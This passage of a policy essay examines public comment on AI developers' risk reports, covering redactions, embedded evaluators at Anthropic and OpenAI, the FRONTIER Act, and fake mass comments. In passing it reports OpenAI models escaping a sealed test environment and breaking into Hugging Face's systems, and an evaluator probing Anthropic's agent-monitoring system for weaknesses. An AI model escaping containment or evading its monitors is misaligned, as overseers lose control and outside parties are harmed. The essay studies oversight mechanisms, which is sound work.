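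| Thresholds | Yes, to dispute how much risk is acceptable | Little, unless a threshold identifies a crucial step in making a weapon | Publish, in general terms for biology |
| Summary results | Yes, with the number of tasks, tries and successes | Some, by showing which models are most useful | Publish by broad type of task |
| Test items | Often, to find faulty tests | Yes in weapons-related fields, and later models may train on them | Publish samples and show the rest to selected reviewers |
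| Safeguard design | In outline, and in detail for some objections | A lot, if the safeguard works only while it is secret | Publish its purpose and failure rate, and withhold the settings |
| Known weaknesses | Yes, at least their existence and seriousness | More than from any other part, until the developer repairs them | Disclose that they exist, with details only after a repair that works |

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found many of their best objections in the parts that are safest to publish. They needed no sensitive information to ask what "severe harm" meant or to think of CrowdStrike. Readers could also raise both objections in the cyberattack case without sensitive information. They could learn from a good summary that the model had one try at each task, and see from a list of broad headings that the red team had left out phishing.

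Reviewers can find other mistakes only by examining the details. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by examining them one at a time. A biologist looking for a wrong answer in a test about pathogens would have to do the same, but nobody should put that test on a public website so that she can check it.

Companies already withhold many of the sensitive details, along with some that look harmless. Vishwarupe and colleagues criticised reports on weapons-related tests for omitting test procedures and the reasons for thresholds. Withholding test procedures is easy to defend in biology, but withholding the reasons for thresholds is harder to defend, because a general explanation of why a company chose a threshold would seldom help anyone build a weapon.

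Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to redact information to protect intellectual property as well as safety. Readers therefore often can't tell which reason explains a redaction unless someone independent has checked it.

### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

The US government had to make a similar choice about chemical plants in the late 1990s. The Clean Air Act requires facilities that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans, and more than 15,000 had to comply. In each plan, the company estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed the plans for publication online because it expected public pressure to make companies prevent accidents. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world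 could then search anonymously for a target.

EPA put the plans online without the accident scenarios, but people could still have requested the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999, the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) blocked such requests for at least a year. In that time, the President had to assess how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. He then had to issue regulations that minimised the risks of both crime and accidents.

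The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release was "real and credible", and that the scenarios would give them "one-stop shopping" for the best targets among the 15,000 facilities. It considered the internet the most dangerous kind of access because people could get the data anonymously.

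The government's other assessment found that disclosure would probably lead to significantly fewer and less severe accidents. According to the final rule, the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the main evidence came from an older programme that published companies' toxic emissions. Plants the press had named as the worst polluters appeared to have cut emissions significantly more than others. Some commenters argued that economic incentives and other regulations explained the cuts, and the agencies accepted that publicity was only one cause.

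Neither assessment quantified the danger or the benefit; the agencies said they lacked the data to estimate how many deaths each approach would prevent or cause. They decided against full publication because a deliberate release would probably do more damage than an accident, and because the added danger would begin at once while companies would take time to respond to public pressure. One commenter objected that accidents had caused real casualties, whereas nobody had successfully attacked an American plant in this way. The agencies replied that law enforcement had recently stopped two plots.

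Their compromise was to open at least 50 reading rooms across the country. Visitors who show photo identification can read the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month and take notes, but they can't make photocopies. When they proposed the rule, the agencies expected local emergency committees to show residents the scenarios for nearby plants, but commenters warned that many committees would be unwilling or unable to. The final rule therefore also lets visitors read all the scenarios for the area where they live or work, in addition to the ten.

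The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), still in force in August 2026, lists the parts of each scenario that EPA may put online. They include the wind speed the company assumed and the safety systems it took into account, but not the distance or the number of people in danger. Residents can also enter an address in an online tool to learn whether an accident might affect it.

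An AI regulator could follow this example by withholding particular facts instead of whole documents, and by treating one facility's information differently from a national database. The law let companies publish their own scenarios, and about 1,000 told EPA they had. The agencies did not consider this a serious danger, because separate disclosures would not give terrorists a searchable list of targets.

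Reading rooms would protect an AI safety case less well. The Department of Justice and EPA allowed handwritten notes partly because building a large database from them would take a great deal of time. A serious weakness in a model's safeguards might fit into one sentence, which a visitor could remember. For such passages, the law's provision for "qualified researchers" is a better precedent. It required EPA to give the scenarios to these researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups, but barred the researchers from passing the information on. Researchers or officials who wilfully break the restrictions face fines but not prison.

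The reading rooms also made the information inconvenient to use, although the government's assessment had found that ease of access was important. Oil & Gas Watch's *A new EPA rule is meant to prevent chemical disasters* says getting information about hazardous chemicals has traditionally been a "headache" for journalists, advocacy groups and people living nearby. On 1 March 2024, EPA introduced an online tool with information about the facilities, but it had removed the tool by late April 2025, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). In July 2026, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the tool as offline, while the reading rooms remained open.

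EPA has since proposed to withdraw most of the public-information requirements it adopted in 2024 and offer limited information through a revised tool. The agency cites security concerns, according to JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued in its comment that too much transparency could help terrorists and hostile states choose targets. EDGI (2026), which campaigns for access to environmental data, argued that communities, workers and emergency services need the information to stay safe. It also objected that EPA had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal by removing the original tool.

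## Can reviewers with inside access replace the public where information must stay secret?

Expert reviewers with inside access can check evidence that a company refuses to publish, and they have found mistakes that the public probably couldn't have found. But companies choose most of these reviewers, negotiate what the reviewers may publish, and decide whether to follow their advice. So public comment would still be useful, especially if reviewers could use the secret evidence to investigate commenters' questions.

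### What a rival could learn from a risk report

Developers object to full disclosure partly because their competitors would read the documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A complete risk report can hardly avoid these subjects, because the danger from a model depends on what it can do, how the company trained it and how its staff use it.

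Competitors can learn something from even a redacted report. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model, Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rival could learn from this that Anthropic had made a large advance in private, though not how.

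The methods behind such an advance are worth much more to a rival, and Anthropic removed many details of this kind from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had interviewed employees and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It was able to publish its main findings: Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and AI accounted for most of the acceleration, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. But METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

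Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The roadmap argument is stronger than an ordinary trade-secret claim, because if rivals copied the methods, everyone might face dangerous models sooner. But it also suits Anthropic commercially, and a company could use it to withhold almost anything that makes its models better. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

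Heavy redaction can leave commenters with a conclusion but not the analysis they need to test it. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A reader who suspects that METR overlooked a bottleneck can't tell which ones it considered.

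The developer in the hypothetical cyberattack case could similarly claim that the types of task it tested and the number of tries were trade secrets. The public would see a score of 2 out of 60 but wouldn't know that the model had only one try or that the red team had left out phishing. The claim would be weak, since a rival would gain almost nothing from knowing the number of tries, but only someone who had read the full text could point that out.

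### Who checks the redactions?

Greenblatt's proposal in Redwood Research would have the company publish its redaction policy and redact only very dangerous information and important intellectual property that has little to do with risk. If it still had to cut something that readers need to judge the risk, it would say so. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would read the full text and report whether the cuts followed the policy. They would also report whether the cuts removed key evidence and were reasonable, because a company could follow a bad policy.

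Greenblatt suggests admitting several groups with different views. Any group could apply, and the company would choose among the applicants by published criteria, such as a large deposit, a number of signatures or proof that the group can keep secrets. Members might have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years.

METR's agreements with companies already include part of this. For its November report, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that it had marked every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers of the two reports can therefore tell how much they have to take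 on trust. However, METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials overrule a company's redactions. The House text would require the largest developers to publish their outside assessments and to describe and justify any redactions. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full assessment in private. A researcher could not request this review and would have to persuade one of those officials to do so. She also couldn't get the assessment from the government under the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts it.

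### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk documents since October 2025. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but could have improved some parts with more analysis.

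METR disagreed more strongly in May. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about employees' use of the model, that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

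METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. By then METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review that took the expected changes into account. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, who had far less contact with the company, prompted no visible change.

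Outsiders could have made some of METR's objections. A reader with only Anthropic's summary of the survey could hardly have known about the missing answer, but could have asked how many people took part. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anybody could have raised that in a public comment. Six months later, METR reported that this kind of acceleration was under way at Anthropic, with newer models.

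### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

An embedded assessment goes further than a document review by giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and records, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, at least one of which would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

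Public commenters could not have done this, and publishing enough detail for them to do it would have helped attackers. However, the assessment involved one person, who tested only part of the monitoring, and the parties had only tentatively planned a follow-up.

The next embedded assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a sealed-off test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour, but they spent six after OpenAI agreed to more visits so that they could settle questions and correct limitations in earlier versions of their report. While there, they also asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

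Even so, the investigators could not query the model or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues call both assessments limited and warn that companies that choose when to invite evaluators may do so when they expect favourable findings.

### What GovAI recommends

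In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, recommended that evaluators stay inside frontier companies continuously, because a company can change its models, tools and monitoring soon after a short review ends. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows the agents to do and whether its models are aligned with its intentions. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for each refusal.

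At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their findings, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company could check a draft and redact sensitive information under narrow rules. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. They would also tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

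The company would then publish a follow-up report stating which recommendations it would adopt and how. A public comment process would create a similar duty to respond, but here the company would answer only the experts. If the company left a serious concern unresolved, the evaluators could take it to the company's board and, as the system matures, to a government body.

Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Companies could give evaluators managed laptops, restrict what they take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, they argue, evaluators might in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to go straight to a rival. This is a good answer to a company that refuses all outside access, but it doesn't settle how much evaluators may publish.

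They also suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. If companies used such clauses, the public might never see the most critical reports, and much of the benefit could be lost.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic allows it, but the FRONTIER Act would require inside review of "very large" developers, meaning those that over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary.

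The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to the Under Secretary and the company at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would have seven days after that deadline to judge whether the response was enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days of the company receiving it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

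This would solve some of the problems of voluntary review. The Under Secretary would have to set conflict-of-interest rules and could order an extra assessment at any time. A company that denied access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Congress would receive an annual report on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, according to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office.

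But each developer would still choose its own verifier, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the failure and the company had ignored the advice. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might encourage more organisations to become verifiers, but it would also remove a reason to be careful.

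The verifiers would also make value judgments, not only technical ones. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers may be well qualified to estimate the chance of an attack, but they have no special authority to decide how much benefit from new products would justify that risk. The bill gives the public no formal role in individual assessments.

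### What the public has that the reviewers lack

| | Public comment | Review with inside access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Published text only | Secret records, staff and live systems, as far as the terms allow |
| Independence | The company can't choose who comments, but commenters may be rivals or have other motives | Depends on who selects and pays the reviewers, and on their ties to the company |
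| Range of viewpoints | Potentially wide | Usually narrow, unless several different groups take part |
| Cost to the company | Preparing a public version and answering comments | Vetting, equipment, supervision and staff time |
| Accountability | Everyone can compare the comment with the reply | Readers must trust the reviewers' judgement of evidence they can't see |

Independence is the most disputed of these. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its work with companies, although they have given it access to their models and tokens (credit for using them). METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

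*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that financial auditors with ties comparable to METR's ties to Anthropic would probably have to withdraw. METR's May review is evidence that it will criticise Anthropic in public despite these ties, but the review doesn't answer Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Supporters of embedded assessment often compare it to the government inspectors who work permanently in American nuclear plants and large banks, but those inspectors represent a regulator that the company can't dismiss.

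The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has closer commercial ties to the company. Anthropic pays it directly for its assessment work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

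Even completely independent experts may all overlook the same problem, such as the missing phishing test. Greenblatt's plan to admit several groups would help, though each would still need the expertise, security and time to handle secret material.

### Have companies kept their September promises?

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

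On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an AI evaluator, company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may also describe the cuts and say whether it thinks they were justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. No other evaluator had this level of access at the time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

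These terms are close to what GovAI recommended, but METR's November report was not a test of them. McCandlish said the work on it had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than it has under the October terms.

OpenAI has granted less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said they would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI's wording supports him, since such access would presumably cover more than "some" of the resources. Goodfire's assessment is also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although some findings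 will be published.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

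### How inside reviewers could help the public comment

METR's November report shows that the public can use an expert report even when the company has redacted much of it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold.

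Anyone can now ask Anthropic whether it agrees and why. The answer matters because crossing the threshold would trigger the company's commitment to show heavily redacted risk reports to outside reviewers. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to the policy. Without METR's figures, outsiders would have had much less to compare that analysis with.

Inside reviewers could also check public comments against evidence that the company can't publish. If a researcher asked whether the cyber tests covered phishing, an embedded evaluator could read all 60 tasks and reply that they didn't, without revealing any of them. In February 2026, an evaluator could also have investigated a question about Anthropic's contractors and perhaps discovered that their biological-weapons filters were off.

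For this to work, the evaluators' contracts would have to let them investigate questions from the public and publish the answers. A company should not be able to block an answer by declining to confirm what its employees said. The evaluators would also need to choose which comments to investigate. If they published their reasons for rejecting the others, people could challenge those choices too.

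## Are there enough qualified commenters, and would mass comments bury them?

There are probably enough qualified people to review every leading developer's risk reports at least once, but few are likely to be experienced, independent and willing to work unpaid. Mass comments are manageable if a developer or regulator has to answer each distinct objection only once. Sorting the comments still takes time, and is getting harder because AI can write thousands that all look different.

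### How many people could review a safety case?

In September 2025, organisations focused on AI safety employed the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Excluding those at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta leaves about 1,000. The count is based on websites and some guesswork. It misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on AI safety without calling it that, and it probably overcounts some institutes that also study other subjects.

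Most of these people have never reviewed a safety case. Only about 100 worked at organisations that mainly evaluate models, half of them at the UK's AI Security Institute and the rest at METR and Apollo Research. METR and Apollo have since agreed to place people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so a public comment process would compete with those placements for the same experts.

The companies' own safety staff can't supply independent reviews, and there may not be many of them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

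Nobody seems to have counted how many outside experts are free of financial ties to the developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the entanglement of academic AI research with industry "runs deep". Its example is an article on AI policy in which, it says, five of the 17 authors had undisclosed business affiliations, though one article can't show how common such ties are.

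Researchers have measured industry ties more systematically in social media research than in AI safety. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 14% of the authors it examined had ties to Meta, more than to any other company. It concluded that few fully independent researchers regularly publish on social media in top journals. AI safety has different funders, so the proportion there could be higher or lower.

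A comment process should ask people to disclose their ties, especially when they comment on whether a risk is acceptable, because other readers can't check that judgment the way they can check a reported technical fault.

### How much work would the reviews take?

The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Suppose five developers each publish four reports a year, and one independent team reviews each report at the same pace:

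5 developers × 4 reports × 4 person-months = 80 person-months, or nearly seven person-years

If the reviewers worked one day a week, as that team did, this would take about 30 people all year, or less than 1% of the working time of the 1,000 people outside the developers. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these invented scenarios show.

| Scenario for five developers | Reports per developer each year | Person-months per review | Teams per report | Total person-years |
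| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer reports, and faster reviews because much of the text is familiar | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Basic calculation | 4 | 4 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Three independent teams | 4 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Three teams, each reviewing four separate dangers in depth | 4 | 16 | 3 | 80 |

The most uncertain assumption is how much work each review takes. The Google DeepMind team examined an argument about one danger from one model, while an Anthropic risk report covers several dangers from many models. But that team lost time because it had little contact with the company, and a later review of the same developer could reuse earlier work.

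Even 80 person-years would be affordable. Assuming for illustration that a reviewer costs $250,000 a year, the total cost would be $20 million, or about $1.7 million in the basic calculation. Both sums are small compared with the billions of dollars that the largest developers spend on AI. A shortage of trained people would be harder to fix quickly, because the heaviest scenario would need most of the specialist evaluators who existed in 2025.

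### Can people comment without reviewing the whole document?

A useful comment can address a single claim, as the CrowdStrike objection to Google DeepMind's safety case did. A statistician who knew nothing about hacking could check whether 60 cyber tasks were enough to support a claim.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that people affected by an agency's decision are likely to have local knowledge useful to the agency. The count of 1,100 does not include such people, for instance nurses who use an AI system on the ward, so there are many more potential commenters than full reviewers.

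However, few qualified people may respond, as happened in the British reactor assessment and Nature's trial of open comment. A regulator that relied on volunteers might therefore receive no comments on an important part of a safety case, and it shouldn't treat their absence as approval.

The regulator could pay specialists to examine particular claims and leave the rest to volunteers. Developers could fund this through a fee, as long as the regulator chose the reviewers. Rewards for individual objections would attract people the regulator hadn't asked, but they would also encourage some to submit hundreds of weak objections in the hope that one qualifies. To discourage this, the regulator could pay only for objections that lead to a correction or a new test.

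### The 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

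Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents per comment. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. The investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on that side.

According to internal documents, the industry campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The companies it hired copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people listed had agreed to take part. One used information stolen in a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

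The FCC voted three to two to repeal the rules. The fake comments may not have affected the result, since the word "cover" suggests the campaign's organisers expected the chairman to favour repeal anyway.

Much of the fakery was crude. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes software that swapped words for near-synonyms. A sentence with eight replaceable parts and three options for each has 6,561 versions. Researchers later recognised the pattern and traced 17 million comments to 20 campaigns. They estimated that only about 800,000 of the 22 million comments were probably both unique and authentic. By some estimates, more than 99% of those 800,000 supported net neutrality, although most of the 22 million opposed it.

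### Weiss's machine-written comments on Medicaid

In October 2019, Weiss tested whether a more capable program could avoid detection. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the public could comment on a federal website. The government was deciding on one applicant's request, as a regulator does when it approves a safety case.

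Weiss fine-tuned the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar requests from 17 other states, after replacing those states' names with Idaho. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and chose 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

Weiss's program then submitted them over about four days from an ordinary laptop. After 897 comments, the website seemed to block the laptop's internet address, so the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The program's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 in the consultation. Weiss told the government which comments were his and withdrew them.

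He also asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to tell the machine-written comments from the others. The 108 who first classified at least five of six easy examples correctly each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 by the program and 50 by other commenters. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

The test has limits, because Weiss discarded about half of the comments he read, kept them short and recruited survey workers rather than government officials, who might have noticed more. But GPT-2 is very weak by the standards of 2026, and a current model would need much less human selection. Some of the GPT-2 comments made substantive points about costs and paperwork. Others described invented experiences, including 35 years as a social worker, which an official might take more seriously than a thousand form letters.

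### Did AI write the recent mass comments?

In the best-known recent case, Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 emails in June 2025 opposing proposed rules to discourage gas heaters. It normally gets fewer than ten comments on an item. The board rejected the rules seven to five. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

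It is not clear that AI wrote the emails, despite that headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI for this campaign but confirmed that the company offers it to clients. The regulator contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two had sent the messages and three knew nothing about them. Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written.

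The replies show that some of the emails were false, but five people are far too few to estimate how many. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders believed they almost certainly influenced it, and the consultant behind the campaign boasted that they made a "massive difference". But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

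CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers wanted an official investigation. ("Astroturf" means an organised campaign disguised as a spontaneous one.) None had formally begun when Takemura wrote. She describes two similar cases. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had not sent the comments on air quality rules submitted under their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not written them. The companies behind both campaigns advertise AI tools, but neither case proves that AI wrote the messages.

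In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) goes further and writes that AI-generated comments are already flooding American rulemaking. His source is a January 2023 article about whether ChatGPT will break the comment process, which is weak evidence of a flood in 2026. The use of false names in public consultations is well documented. Large-scale AI commenting is plausible and cheap but much harder to prove, partly because good machine-written comments don't look machine-written.

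### What volume can affect

An American agency does not have to follow the majority of its commenters. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, therefore calls the alarm over fake comments "over-wrought" and says it rests on a misunderstanding of the process, though it also finds "nothing good" about them. This argument is strongest for technical questions. A million comments saying that a model is safe don't make up for a missing phishing test. If a comment points out that the test is missing, the developer still has to run it or explain why it doesn't matter, even if the comment is filed under a false name like "Elvis Presley", which was used at least ten times in the net neutrality consultation.

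The number of comments is more likely to sway officials when they have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Southern Californian board had elected and appointed members, who could reasonably care how many residents objected. An AI regulator's political leaders might react the same way to 20,000 emails demanding a model's release. Requiring them to answer arguments wouldn't prevent this, but they would have to give a reason for their decision other than the number of emails.

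Mass comments also take time to process. According to Caputo, the Environmental Protection Agency had to process 700,000 comments when it tightened its standard for fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number and published a 200-page explanation, although scientific disputes and the threat of lawsuits would have slowed it down anyway. Caputo says that agencies faced with so many comments give priority to sophisticated parties who might sue. A careful comment from someone unlikely to sue, such as a nurse, could therefore get less attention when there are many other comments.

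A flood of fake comments can also discredit real commenters. About 250 people spoke to Southern California's air regulator at its meeting, many of them worried about costs, and at least two of the emails it received were genuine. Opponents can now dismiss these people's concerns as part of a fake campaign.

Many distinct technical objections would be worse for an AI developer than a million form letters. Suppose someone uses a model to write 1,000 plausible objections to a safety case, each about a different test or assumption. If an engineer needs two hours to check each one, checking them all would take about a person-year, and most may turn out to be worthless. A rival could do this to delay a release. A developer could also take advantage of the volume by answering 50 weak objections at length and ignoring the strong one.

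### Grouping duplicates

Software can group comments with similar wording, and researchers used it to do this with the net neutrality campaigns. This works well for copied text, but it would have missed most of the connections among Weiss's comments, because his model wrote each one differently.

Caputo proposes that AI should group comments by the issue they raise, so that the agency can answer each issue once. The agency could count duplicates as a sign of public concern without treating them as separate technical evidence. In the cyberattack case, 10,000 comments that the model got only one try at each task would need one answer. But the software might put a comment about a different fault, such as the testers switching off the model's web access, in the same group. If the developer published the groups, the commenter could see where her comment went and object.

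### Checking identities

An agency could ask commenters to confirm an email address or prove that they are real people. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. CAPTCHAs would have stopped his 2019 program, but they are less reliable now that AI systems can read images and operate a browser. Caputo also suggests software that recognises AI-written text, but calls these techniques "nascent". Such software would penalise people who use AI to improve their English, even if their objections are sound.

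Checking identities after comments are submitted works poorly. In Southern California, fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied. Checking beforehand would prevent most false attribution, as long as the check required more than a name and address, which the net neutrality campaigns already had. It would also deter employees who want to report a problem anonymously, but a regulator could verify them in private and publish their comments without their names. Neither check shows whether a comment is correct, so identity checks are more useful for estimating public opinion than for finding errors in a safety case.

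### Forms tied to numbered claims

Structured comments are easier to collect on a safety case than on most government proposals, because a safety case already consists of claims and evidence. The developer could number each claim and ask commenters which one they dispute, why, and on what evidence. Caputo suggests a similar form for rulemaking, with an AI assistant to help people who don't know the technical terms.

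The form would make comments easier to sort and expose many empty ones, but it would not stop automated comments, since a language model can fill in a form as easily as it writes a letter. The form would also need a space for omissions, because nobody could attach a comment about the missing phishing test to a numbered claim if the developer had made no claim about phishing. Caputo acknowledges that fixed categories can miss nuance and would still accept ordinary letters.

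### AI-assisted sorting and reviewing

AI could also do a first assessment of whether an objection is sound. Caputo describes ways to use AI in rulemaking but says agencies would first need to test the systems in their own fields. OpenAI's audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro gives a rough idea of how accurate such a tool might be. Between 70% and 87% of the warnings from the audit's automated filter were correct, depending on who made the final decision. The audit gives much less information about how many faults the filter missed, and in a comment process, missing a sound objection is a more serious mistake than flagging an unsound one.

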